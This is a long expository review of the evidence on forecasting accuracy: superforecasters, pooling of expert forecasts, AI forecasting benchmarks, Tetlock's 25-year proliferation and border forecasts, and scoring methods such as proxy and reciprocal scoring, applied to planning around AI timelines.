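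Good forecasters differed from bad ones in their style of thinking. Tetlock called people who applied one big idea everywhere hedgehogs, and people who combined many smaller ideas foxes. Foxes were more accurate, and when events surprised them, they revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. Collins reports that the average hedgehog forecast was nevertheless about as accurate as the average fox forecast. It beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the average fox forecast beat about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs made bigger mistakes, but in opposite directions, so the mistakes partly cancelled out when averaged. A ministry might therefore get a decent pooled forecast from a panel of AI experts who each rely on one big theory, provided that the theories don't all lead to early dates or all to late ones.

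### The lead over intelligence analysts

The IARPA tournament that produced the superforecasters ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organisers chose questions on which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company Good Judgment, say the Good Judgment Project was 35–72% more accurate than the four other teams.

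The project's most famous result is a comparison with US intelligence analysts, who had their own prediction market and access to classified information. Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official who managed the programme, and his colleagues compared the project's best method with the analysts' market on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's method was 34.7% more accurate, with an average score of about 0.15 against 0.23 (lower is better). In popular retellings, this became a claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%.

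Leech and Yagudin object that the figure compares ways of combining forecasts as well as people. The winning method, "all surveys logit", took recent forecasts from selected participants, gave more weight to those with better records, more expertise and more promising psychological profiles, and then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. The analysts' market did none of this. When the project's own volunteers traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts, and the simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Roughly the same volunteers could therefore lose to the analysts, tie with them or beat them, depending on the method used to combine their forecasts. Goldstein's team also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.

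The winning pool mixed a few dozen superforecasters with thousands of ordinary participants. Leech and Yagudin originally described it as a team of superforecasters, but corrected themselves after a reader pointed out the error. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept the correction. They say they have no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and that superforecasters had no market of their own that year.

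Their reply relies on the following year, when superforecasters did have a market. Its accuracy did not differ statistically significantly from that of all surveys logit on the same questions. If all surveys logit beat the analysts' market by a third, and a superforecaster market matches all surveys logit, then superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts under the same rules. This argument is reasonable, and it suggests that choosing the right people can achieve about as much as an elaborate formula. But it combines results from two different years, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two methods are equally accurate.

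Some of the analysts' forecasts may also have been outside their expertise. Christian Ruhl, who has written about forecasting in government, notes in the same discussion that a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the price of the rouble. A classified market also has few traders, which tends to make its prices less accurate.

Comparing crowds with experts' written work is harder still. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, examined a study that found the analysts' market more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. To score the reports, five outside analysts read them and estimated the probability that each one implied. Mandel found that the readers' average accuracy scores on these estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the scores on their own forecasts, so the measured accuracy of a report may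 have depended mostly on who read it. Anyone who turns an AI researcher's essay into a probability faces the same problem.

### Pooled forecasts against individual ones

Economists have produced cleaner evidence on pooling forecasts by asking people to predict the results of experiments. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) had nearly 10,000 online workers do a simple task under 18 conditions, which included various rates of pay and comparisons with other workers. They told 208 academic experts how much effort workers made under three of the conditions and asked them to predict the other 15. The average of the experts' forecasts missed by 5% of the typical score, while individual experts missed by 8% on average. Over the 15 conditions, the average forecast beat 96% of the experts. Averaging the forecasts of only five experts already improved accuracy substantially.

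On some conditions, most of the experts beat the average, but few outperformed it across all fifteen. The 96% figure therefore describes performance over a list of questions. Someone with only one question, such as when AI will automate office work, can't assume that the pooled answer will be closer than 96% of the individual ones.

Nicholas Otis found a similar benefit from averaging experts' forecasts about policies. He collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academics about seven large randomized trials in countries including Kenya and Sweden. Individual experts correctly identified the more effective of two policies 65% of the time. The average forecast of 30 experts did so 86% of the time, and averaging just ten gave most of that improvement.

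In both studies, the crowd consisted of experts. The results are good evidence for asking many experts instead of one, but they don't support replacing experts with a crowd of amateurs.

### What knowledge of the subject adds

DellaVigna and Pope also looked for signs that would identify the better experts in advance. Academic rank didn't help, and full professors were if anything less accurate than assistant professors. Experts with more citations did slightly worse. Having published on the topic of a condition made no difference, and doctoral students were at least as accurate as the academics. When asked to guess these results, the experts wrongly expected highly cited colleagues to do better.

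Whether non-experts forecast as well as the academic experts depended on how the researchers measured accuracy. Undergraduates made somewhat larger errors than the experts, MBA students significantly larger errors and online workers much larger ones. But all these groups ranked the conditions from least to most effective about as well as the experts did. The online workers' pooled ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.83 for the experts. The non-experts had misjudged how hard people would work in general, which made their numerical forecasts less accurate but didn't affect their rankings. This gives more reason to trust a lay crowd on which occupations AI will automate first than on when it will automate them.

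A much larger data set shows a similar pattern. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers ask others to predict the results of their studies. According to the platform, it drew 53,298 forecasts from more than 4,700 people, and 66 of the projects had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field of the study didn't improve accuracy.

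Forecasters on the site also overestimated effects on average. Because they shared this bias, adding more forecasters wouldn't remove it. DellaVigna and Vivalt propose shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to accurate forecasters. Extremizing would have moved many of these forecasts the wrong way. The researchers knew which correction to make because they had 66 sets of results, and nobody has such results for forecasts about 2050.

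Social scientists were generally no better than the public at predicting how society would change during the first year of COVID-19. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, gave 86 teams of scientists about three years of monthly US data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. The teams and 802 members of the public, who saw the same data, predicted the next twelve months, from May 2020. The scientists were significantly more accurate than the public on four of the twelve measures. They beat all three simple statistical methods used for comparison on only one measure. In a second round six months later, with newer data and 120 teams, they beat all three on five.

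This study is an exception to the finding that field expertise doesn't help, because scientists with expertise in the measure they were predicting were more accurate than those without it. Teams were also more accurate if they drew on several disciplines, used simpler models and based their predictions on past data. Perhaps knowing how a particular series of numbers has behaved is more useful than knowing a field's theories. The comparison with the public also used typical errors, so it doesn't show whether pooling all the scientists' predictions would have beaten pooling all the laypeople's.

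Forecasters and experts also perform similarly on questions about disease itself. In the best study that Leech and Yagudin found, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of experts, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues, in which the forecasters led by about 3%.

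These differences may be small because knowledge has diminishing returns. Gardner and Tetlock think that in politics and economics, people who read a good newspaper attentively already have most of the knowledge that helps with prediction. The studies may also have removed any advantage specialists get from knowing which data to look for, since DellaVigna and Pope gave everyone three results to start from and the Forecasting Collaborative gave everyone the historical data. Leech and Yagudin suspect that expertise matters more in machine learning, where a forecaster has to understand how models' abilities grow with computing power, but they have only 40% confidence in this group of claims.

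### Choosing people by their past accuracy

Past accuracy was a better guide to forecasting skill than credentials were. DellaVigna and Pope found that people who predicted one condition well tended to predict the others well. Non-experts who were 100 points more accurate on a simple pay condition were on average 30 points more accurate on other conditions, but for experts the gain was only 9 points. DellaVigna and Pope then used such measures to select the most promising fifth of undergraduates and doctoral students. On forecasts not used in the selection, these students were 15% more accurate than the average expert.

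DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that some people were consistently more accurate from one study to the next. A panel of motivated repeat forecasters did better than others, but people who were simply frequent visitors to the site did not. In the 100 projects, people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, whereas in the earlier experiment confidence had gone with greater accuracy among doctoral students, MBA students and online workers. Weighting forecasters by their confidence could therefore make a pooled forecast worse.

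The Good Judgment Project put its superforecasters into elite teams, where they became more accurate. If they had only been lucky, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average. Some of the improvement came from working with good colleagues, so selection doesn't explain all of it.

A short tournament is much less reliable for finding talent. Only one of the top teams in the Forecasting Collaborative's first round was also among the winners of the second. Many entrants competed on a handful of measures in an unusual year, so some were bound to do well by luck. A ministry that hires the winner of a single forecasting contest may be hiring someone who was lucky rather than skilled.

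### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems used to forecast much worse than skilled humans and are now roughly level with the best individuals, though their exact standing depends on the test. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI systems and people to predict future events. In its October 2025 results, reported by Metaculus (2026), superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 (lower is better). The median member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year as AI models overtook them. A linear extrapolation of the trend had AI matching superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

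Metaculus has run contests between a team of its best human forecasters and a team of the best bots. The humans led in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though in one quarter the lead was small enough to be due to chance. In May 2026, the humans led the best individual AI model on Metaculus's continuing leaderboard by about 16 points, and models were gaining around 0.9 points a month.

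That leaderboard tests models with simple instructions. Developers get better results by adding software that searches for information, makes several forecasts and combines them. Metaculus estimates that this improvement is equivalent to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. According to Astral Codex Ten, a system of this type from the startup Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, behind two humans, but was in 40th place partway through the summer contest. The top ten at that point included two AI systems and only two of the ten leading humans from the spring. Each contest has about fifty questions, so luck affects the results a good deal, and Astral Codex Ten judged the best humans and the best AI systems too close to tell apart. Stronger models have come out since then, so AI may already be ahead.

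Some earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters rested on weaker evidence, because researchers had tested the systems on questions that had already resolved, where a search could turn up an article written after the event. One such system scored 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers also tested it on 64 open questions, but they compared those forecasts with market prices and said the sample was too small to show which was more accurate.

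Averaging a thousand runs of an AI forecaster is inexpensive but helps much less than averaging a thousand independent forecasts. The copies all learned from the same data in the same way, so they share mistakes that averaging doesn't remove. If the errors of any two copies had a correlation of 0.9, a hundred copies would be worth about 1.1 independent forecasters.

The experience of bot developers fits this. Metaculus recommends combining three to seven forecasts from different families of models. One successful developer added xAI's model Grok because its errors were less correlated with those of the other models. Telling copies of one model to play different characters brought little or no improvement in two small trials. Several different models are therefore a small crowd, though probably less varied than one would expect from their number, because their developers train them on much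 of the same text.

The same problem could also arise in human crowds. In an experiment with 991 people, an AI assistant made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate. If most members of a panel consult the same two or three models before answering, each may become more accurate, but the panel may gain less from pooling their forecasts.

### Why these results may not carry over to decades

None of these studies tested forecasts over a period close to the one the ministry needs. Forecasts in the Good Judgment Project mostly covered months, and "long-term" in Tetlock's book usually meant three to five years, as Muehlhauser (2019) explains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. Forecasters in the economists' experiments only had to predict how people would respond to known conditions, whereas someone forecasting AI in 2050 also has to predict the conditions.

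Accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead, but it may fall slowly. Muehlhauser found that the decline over five years in Tetlock's book was smaller than he had assumed from descriptions of it. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, an online discussion of his essay, quotes his account of an unpublished chart from the Good Judgment Project. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at telling which events would happen. Superforecasters did much better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with a slow decline over longer periods.

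Participants in that discussion gave good reasons not to extend the curve. Its shape depends on the questions. Forecasts of whether the sun will exist would be accurate and forecasts of coin flips would be useless, however far ahead they were made. Many tournament questions also asked whether something would happen by a certain date. As that date approaches, less time remains for a surprise and part of the answer is already known, so forecasters would seem to improve even if they were equally good at predicting next week and next year.

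Short-term and long-term questions may also call for different skills. Over six months most things stay much as they are, so a forecaster can do well by starting from base rates and following the news closely. Over twenty-five years the answer depends more on which trends continue, and a theory of the subject might matter more. Hedgehogs in Tetlock's study defended themselves by saying that the questions had been too short to show the deep trends they understood. Collins notes that this defence is weak because the hedgehogs believed in conflicting trends, so only a few of them could be right. But some may have been right, and five years of results could not show which. Testing the defence requires forecasts that are already decades old, and Tetlock had collected a few.

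## Forecasts checked ten to twenty-five years later

As a side project, Tetlock asked experts in 1988 and again in 1997 to forecast the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of those periods ended in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues published the results in 2024. These results are probably the best evidence so far on whether anyone can forecast as far ahead as the ministry needs to.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

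Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 1988 forecasters and eleven of the 1997 forecasters counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Nobody tested their knowledge. To count as experts in 1988, they only had to agree that a good portion of their career had involved nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. In 1997, they were supposed to claim expertise only if they had written about the subject. Nine of the 1997 forecasters counted as experts on borders and secession under a similar rule. The rest were highly educated generalists, so the study didn't test superforecasters.

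The proliferation questions were whether each of 21 candidates, from Pakistan and Iran to Sweden, would officially declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verified test explosion. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because they were on the list in both years, so there were five changes in 42 questions, a base rate of 12% over 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secession and border changes, such as whether Sudan would split or the border between Russia and Ukraine would move. Nine of those changes happened, a base rate of 23%.

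Forecasters chose from eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers told them to answer zero if they thought the right figure was closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. This rounding makes little difference to Brier scores but a great deal to logarithmic scores, so the researchers changed every zero to 1% before computing the logarithmic scores. They also asked for quick guesses, and most people finished the proliferation questions in about an hour.

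| Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Proliferation: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Proliferation: always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

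Over all three periods, the average error was 0.034 for proliferation experts and 0.057 for other forecasters. On border questions, experts averaged 0.097 and everyone else 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance. Both groups beat a rule that gave every border question the true base rate, which nobody could have known in 1997. Error grew by roughly 0.005 a year on border questions, compared with 0.002 on proliferation questions.

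The proliferation experts were better mainly at distinguishing countries that would declare within 25 years from those that wouldn't. They gave the first group an average probability of 72% and the second 9%, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. The two groups of forecasters had almost the same calibration. The experts also raised fewer false alarms. When they put a probability above 50%, the event failed to happen 23% of the time, against 45% for the others. Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate a danger that makes their field look important. The experts' lower false-alarm rate is some evidence against the same suspicion about AI researchers, although AI researchers may have a financial stake in their field that proliferation experts lacked.

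These results depend on very few events. The averages and spreads in the paper imply that about half of the experts' lead at 25 years came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, which accounted for about one forecast in nine. The statistical tests treated each country in each period as a separate observation, giving 126 in all, but a country that declares within ten years has also declared within 25, so there is less evidence than the count of 126 implies. Still, the experts' lead doesn't come only from easy cases such as Sweden. They also did better when the researchers looked only at the three countries that declared, those three plus Iran, or a longer list that added Iraq, Syria and Libya.

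In 1997, one proliferation expert reasoned that many states could build a bomb but that strong forces deterred most of them. The expert worried about South Asia and North Korea because sanctions seemed too weak to overcome nationalism there, and judged that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers. North Korea, in this view, was five to ten years away. From the pattern of forecasts, the researchers think most of the proliferation experts reasoned this way and outsiders didn't. They also suspect that four questions would reproduce most of the experts' forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, whether alliances could reassure it, and whether pressure or help could persuade it to stop. If so, much of the expertise lay in knowing what to ask, and a generalist given these questions might have done nearly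 as well.

### What pooling added

To see how much pooling helped, the researchers drew 500 random crowds of each size and scored each crowd's combined forecast. With enough members, crowds beat the average individual and the base-rate rule on both subjects and over all three periods. Each additional member helped less than the one before. Pooling helped most at 25 years, when individual forecasts were worst.

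The pooled forecasts also beat most of their individual contributors. The share they beat tended to rise as the period lengthened, and was higher for borders than for proliferation. A few people did better than Satopää's regularized Bayesian aggregator at 5 or at 25 years, but nobody beat it over the three periods combined when it pooled everyone's forecasts.

On proliferation, a pool of experts did better than a pool of the other forecasters, so averaging didn't make up for what the others didn't know. On borders, the pool of non-experts did slightly better. Pooling may also look more useful here than it would elsewhere, because forecasters couldn't give a probability between zero and 10%, which added rounding errors that averaging partly removes.

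### Testing the results against altered histories

History runs only once, so a forecaster with poor judgment can score well by luck. Tetlock and colleagues therefore rescored the forecasts as if some outcomes had been different. When they assumed that Iran had become a nuclear power between 2008 and 2022, the experts' advantage rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. When they assumed that Iran's bomb had also set off an arms race that gave nuclear weapons to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, everyone's scores got much worse, but the experts' advantage was still 0.36. They also rescored the border forecasts as if Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had broken away, one at a time, and the two groups remained about equal.

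These tests are easier for the experts than they look. The experts had taken Iran more seriously than the others had, so a history in which Iran gets the bomb was likely to help them. A history in which Pakistan or North Korea had not built nuclear weapons would be a harder test. In 2022 the researchers asked colleagues how plausible such changes in nuclear status were, and the colleagues rated only Iran's as even moderately plausible. But people who know how events turned out tend to think they had to happen, so these ratings are weak evidence of how plausible the alternatives were.

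In 1997, the proliferation experts gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. If one had happened by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against the others' 0.73. The absence of an attack doesn't show that the experts were right about the risk. Even if the true chance had been 5% every year, there would still have been a 28% chance of 25 years without an attack.

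### How small risks add up

Anyone who turns a yearly chance into a long-range forecast has to work out how it accumulates. If an event has a probability *f* of happening in any year, and the years are independent, the chance of avoiding it for *T* years is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *T* times. The chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵀ*.

A risk of 1% a year comes to 63.4% over a century. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1%, which is far too low. The error can also be large over shorter periods. If the risk stays constant, someone who gives an event a 10% chance in five years should give it 19% in ten and 41% in twenty-five.

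Tetlock's forecasters raised their probabilities for longer periods, by an average of 4 percentage points from five to ten years and another 8 points from ten to twenty-five. The formula described their answers better than simple addition did, but when people started from 10% or more, their later forecasts mostly rose too little. The proliferation experts came closest to the formula. The researchers favor anchoring as the explanation, meaning that people settle on a first number and then adjust it too little. A forecaster who starts too high and then barely adjusts may still end up about right at 25 years, because the two errors offset each other.

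A forecast that rises more slowly than the formula can be correct, because the formula applies only if the forecaster knows the yearly risk. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%. Their chance for the first year is 1%, but their chance for the century should be 43% rather than the formula's 63%, since a long quiet period would suggest that the risk was zero. The same thing happens when a group's forecasts are averaged. The experts' average chances of nuclear war were 5% over ten years, 11% over twenty-five and 40% over a hundred, very close to what a constant risk implies. The other forecasters' averages were 13%, 18% and 42%, when a constant risk would have given about 75% over a hundred years. Some of them probably anchored, but a group that mixes worried and unworried people would produce a flatter average even if every member calculated correctly.

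### Predicting the long-run effects of policies

Forecasts about nuclear weapons describe what the world will be like, but a ministry also needs to know what effect its own actions will have, such as whether retraining will raise people's earnings ten years later. Randomized trials can answer such questions because they assign people to a programme by lot and compare them with those who missed out. Bernard and Schoenegger's *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024) used seven such trials and collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people.

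The trials also let them avoid most of the wait. Short-run results, typically from about two years after the start, were already available, and results from between the fifth and tenth years were due soon. In *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, the Manifund page where he raised money for part of the work, Bernard explains that predicting a tenth-year result from second-year data is much like making an eight-year forecast, since nobody outside the trial can know what happened in between.

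Academics and experienced forecasters both did better than lay people. Participants gave a central estimate and a range of likely effects. The experienced forecasters beat the academics on a logarithmic score for the whole range, but their central estimates were no more accurate. All the groups were overconfident, but the experienced forecasters were less so, which seems to explain much of their lead. This advantage matters to someone planning around a date for AI, because a range of 2030 to 2070 leads to different plans from a range of 2045 to 2055, even though both have the same midpoint.

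Few experienced forecasters took part. Bernard had hoped for 30 but says most were busy and many wanted more than $50 an hour. He spent $1,100 on them, enough for about eleven people at $50 an hour for the planned two hours each. The differences he found were still statistically significant, but another group of forecasters might have produced somewhat different ones.

Neither the academics nor the experienced forecasters consistently beat simple benchmarks. Bernard and Schoenegger also gave randomly chosen participants advice on good forecasting, details of the programme or information about the place where it ran, and found no sign that any of this helped. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, found a similar result for ordinary experiments. Across five studies, 640 behavioural scientists did no better, and often worse, than simple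 rules such as assuming that behavioural interventions have no effect. The scientists also overestimated the effects of interventions studied in their field, so a ministry asking experts how much its programme will achieve might do well to start from a low figure and ask for reasons to raise it.

### Grading old technology forecasts

Predictions about technology are closer in subject to AI, and there are thousands of old ones. Muehlhauser tried to learn from them in his 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, but most of his attempts failed because of the problems described earlier, such as vague wording and missing probabilities. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robots to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it could beat people at chess. He also points out that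 the old studies weren't experiments, so when one method did better than another, it is hard to tell whether the method was the reason.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Limits to Growth* and the first report of the UN's climate panel, and managed to check 435 of them. Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. Economic forecasts were the least accurate. Predicted events were about as likely to come early as late. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead were as accurate as forecasts for ten.

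The grading method helps explain the last result. Mullins generally counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Allowing more error over longer periods hides much of any decline in accuracy. An earlier study by the same company, limited to technology, found that forecasts more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones. Mullins also had to leave out over 40% of the gradable forecasts for lack of time or information, and those that remained may have been clearer or more ordinary than the rest. Mullins reports that every kind of forecast beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser didn't find the study's model of uninformed guessing convincing.

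In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made a famous list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Eight experts later graded the list for a study by Richard Albright and judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The successes included widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts straight to homes. The failures included human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, tries to work out how confident the two men had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations probabilities of up to 83% (odds of five to one on), so they must have thought the innovations on the main list more likely than that. A forecaster who gave 90% to a hundred such items and saw 45 come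 true would have an average Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gave a more favorable assessment, rating the accuracy of 1990s forecasts about military technology in 2020 as "respectably high". One possible reason is that military equipment takes decades to develop and stays in service for decades, so people in the 1990s could already see much of what armies would have in 2020. Assessments also use different methods, however, and Kott and Perconti warn that this makes them hard to compare.

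### Does long-range prediction fail in general?

Sceptics think no forecaster should expect to do well over such periods, because small events can send a complex society down a different path and nobody can measure those events well enough to predict which one. On this view, a group that does well over 25 years has been lucky. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who suggested in 2012 that where people can't see around the bend, "perhaps it is better not to try". Tetlock was once close to the sceptics' view. Open Philanthropy quotes him as writing that there was no evidence anyone could forecast geopolitics or the economy ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from lucky hits. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* cites his 2005 book as a reason for pessimism about predicting the far future, although the forecasts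 scored in that book mostly covered five years or less.

In the same journal issue as Jervis's article, Tetlock and two colleagues replied that complex systems can still contain "pockets of predictability". The results for proliferation and borders fit that reply fairly well, as does work on economic statistics. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tested simple statistical models on ten variables from many countries and found that they could be reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead. A random walk, which takes today's value as the best guess and widens the range with time, suited variables that drift instead of returning to an average. However, a forecast may need a very wide range to be well calibrated over 25 years, and a range that wide might not be much help to a ministry.

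Sceptics can answer that Tetlock and colleagues chose questions on which forecasters had a good chance of doing well, in a fairly calm period, and the researchers admit this. They also complain that both sides can explain away almost any result, and suggest that each side state its predictions in advance. In their example, sceptics predict that expertise will make no difference beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the other side predicts an advantage of 0.20, give or take 0.15.

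Those bets can be tested on the study's own results. If both predictions follow bell curves and the measured effects have a standard error of 0.1, the advantage of 0.40 in proliferation favours the optimists by about 23 to 1, and the slight disadvantage of 0.08 in borders favours the sceptics by between 3 and 4 to 1. Together the two results favour the optimists by only about 6 to 1, and the true figure should be lower because the observations overlap and the researchers wrote down the bets after seeing the data. This is enough to reject the claim that long-range expertise is always useless, but it doesn't show that expertise will help on a new subject.

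Tetlock and colleagues also extrapolated their error curves. They estimate that a century out, proliferation experts would still beat someone who answers 50% to every question, while forecasts about borders would lose that advantage soon after 50 years. Beating 50% is a low standard for rare events. On the proliferation questions over 25 years, always answering 50% gives an error score of 0.25, while always answering zero gives 0.12.

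### Which result an AI timeline question resembles

The researchers think nuclear proliferation was more predictable than border changes because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while theories of why borders move are much weaker. Advanced AI also has physical requirements that specialists can track, such as chips and electricity, so an AI engineer's forecast of when a system will be able to do an accountant's work deserves some extra weight. Whether firms will adopt the system and laws will allow it is closer to the border questions, where specialists had no advantage. The ministry needs forecasts of both capability and adoption, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was asked only whether such a system will exist at a given cost.

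Forecasting nuclear proliferation is only partly comparable to forecasting when AI will reach a milestone. The proliferation experts were good at sorting 21 candidates into likely and unlikely ones, but forecasting a single AI milestone means giving the right probability that it will happen by a given year, and the experts were barely better calibrated than anyone else. They could also study countries that had already built bombs, whereas nobody has yet seen AI take over all office work. This makes the AI question more like the one about nuclear war, where the two groups gave almost the same answers for 50 and 100 years ahead.

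Forecasters could also do well on Tetlock's questions by expecting little to change. Someone who said that no candidate would become a declared nuclear power within 25 years would have been right 88% of the time. AI has been changing quickly, as its progress at forecasting shows. Forecasters who earned good records by assuming that most things stay the same may do the same with AI, which could make their dates too late. They could also make the opposite mistake, as Kahn and Wiener did when they assumed that a period of fast progress would extend to nearly every technology.

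The panel's AI forecast amounts to a chance of about 40% of reaching the milestone by 2050 and 80% by 2100. A constant chance of 2.1% a year, starting in 2026, produces almost exactly those figures. The experts may have reached them in some other way, but a constant yearly chance suits earthquakes better than a technology in which each advance builds on the last. If AI keeps improving, the yearly chance should rise as systems get closer to the milestone. If an obstacle stalls progress, the chance should fall. The ministry would plan differently in those two cases, but it can't tell from a single date of 2050 which one the experts expect.

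## How forecasts can be scored against other forecasts

An expert might need several days to work out how the yearly chance of automation will change, and the ministry couldn't check the answer for decades. But it could compare the expert's forecast with other people's right away and pay more when they are close. Researchers call this intersubjective scoring. It pays people for predicting what others will say, so it works only if their best prediction of others' answers matches what they believe themselves.

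Paying forecasters early also helps with questions about catastrophes. The employee who reported a zero chance of bankruptcy did so because a failed firm pays nobody, and would have less reason to if the firm paid before the quarter ended.

### Paying for agreement

In the simplest method, two people answer the same question separately and earn more the closer their answers are to each other. Lehmann traces it to a 2004 computer game in which two players labelled the same picture and scored when their labels matched. The designers, von Ahn and Dabbish, paired players at random for each picture and banned some words, so that players couldn't agree on a trick such as typing the same letter every time.

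When two players are paid for typing the same label, one who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other probably doesn't know the species. Waggoner and Chen show in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that paying for agreement draws out what everyone knows that everyone knows, rather than what each person believes. If forecasts were scored this way, an engineer with good private evidence for automation by 2030 would do best to answer 2050, the panel's published median, because a stranger would most likely give that answer.

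The more elaborate methods are designed to make honesty an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing theirs alone. Honesty is then a forecaster's best strategy only if the others are honest too, whereas a proper scoring rule, used when the outcome is known, makes it best whatever the others do. The same payments may also allow dishonest equilibria, some of which pay forecasters more.

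### Scoring against a stand-in for the outcome

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, score each forecast against a pooled forecast instead of one other person's answer. If *y* is the forecast and *c* is the pooled forecast, the score is

1 − (*y* − *c*)².

The expected penalty is (*y* − the expected value of *c*)² plus the variance of *c*. A forecaster can't change the variance, so their best report is their expected value of *c*. This matches their honest belief if *c* is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true probability on average, though it may be too high or too low on any one question. The actual outcome is unbiased, because an event with a 20% probability counts as 1 a fifth of the time and as 0 otherwise. The ordinary Brier score, reversed so that higher is better, is therefore a special case of this method.

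Scoring forecasters against a good pooled forecast can be more informative than scoring them against the outcome. Suppose one forecaster says 20% and another says 60%, when the right probability is 20%. The 60% forecaster will score better against the outcome a fifth of the time, but the 20% forecaster will always score better against a pooled forecast below 40%. If the pooled forecast is 50%, however, the 60% forecaster will always score better. Asking more questions doesn't help if the crowd makes the same mistake on all of them.

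Witkowski and colleagues pool forecasts by extremizing the crowd's mean with an exponent of 2, which had worked well in the Good Judgment Project. They accept that the result will be slightly biased in practice, but think forecasters probably won't know in which direction. However, the direction may be easy to guess if the organiser publishes the formula. An exponent of 2 turns a crowd mean of 20% into 5.9%, so someone who agrees with the crowd would score best by reporting 5.9%. The organiser would then be rewarding people for imitating an adjustment that may not suit forecasts about 2050. Using the plain mean avoids that problem but keeps any bias the crowd already has.

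The theory also assumes that forecasters expect the pooled forecast to be right on average, which the engineer doesn't. Someone who thinks the crowd's date is twenty years too late will earn the most by reporting what the crowd is likely to say.

### Two teams that predict each other

Reciprocal scoring is designed to give forecasters a reason to trust the forecasts they are predicting. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with strong track records and dividing them into two separate teams. Each forecaster's prize depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and aim for the truth, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

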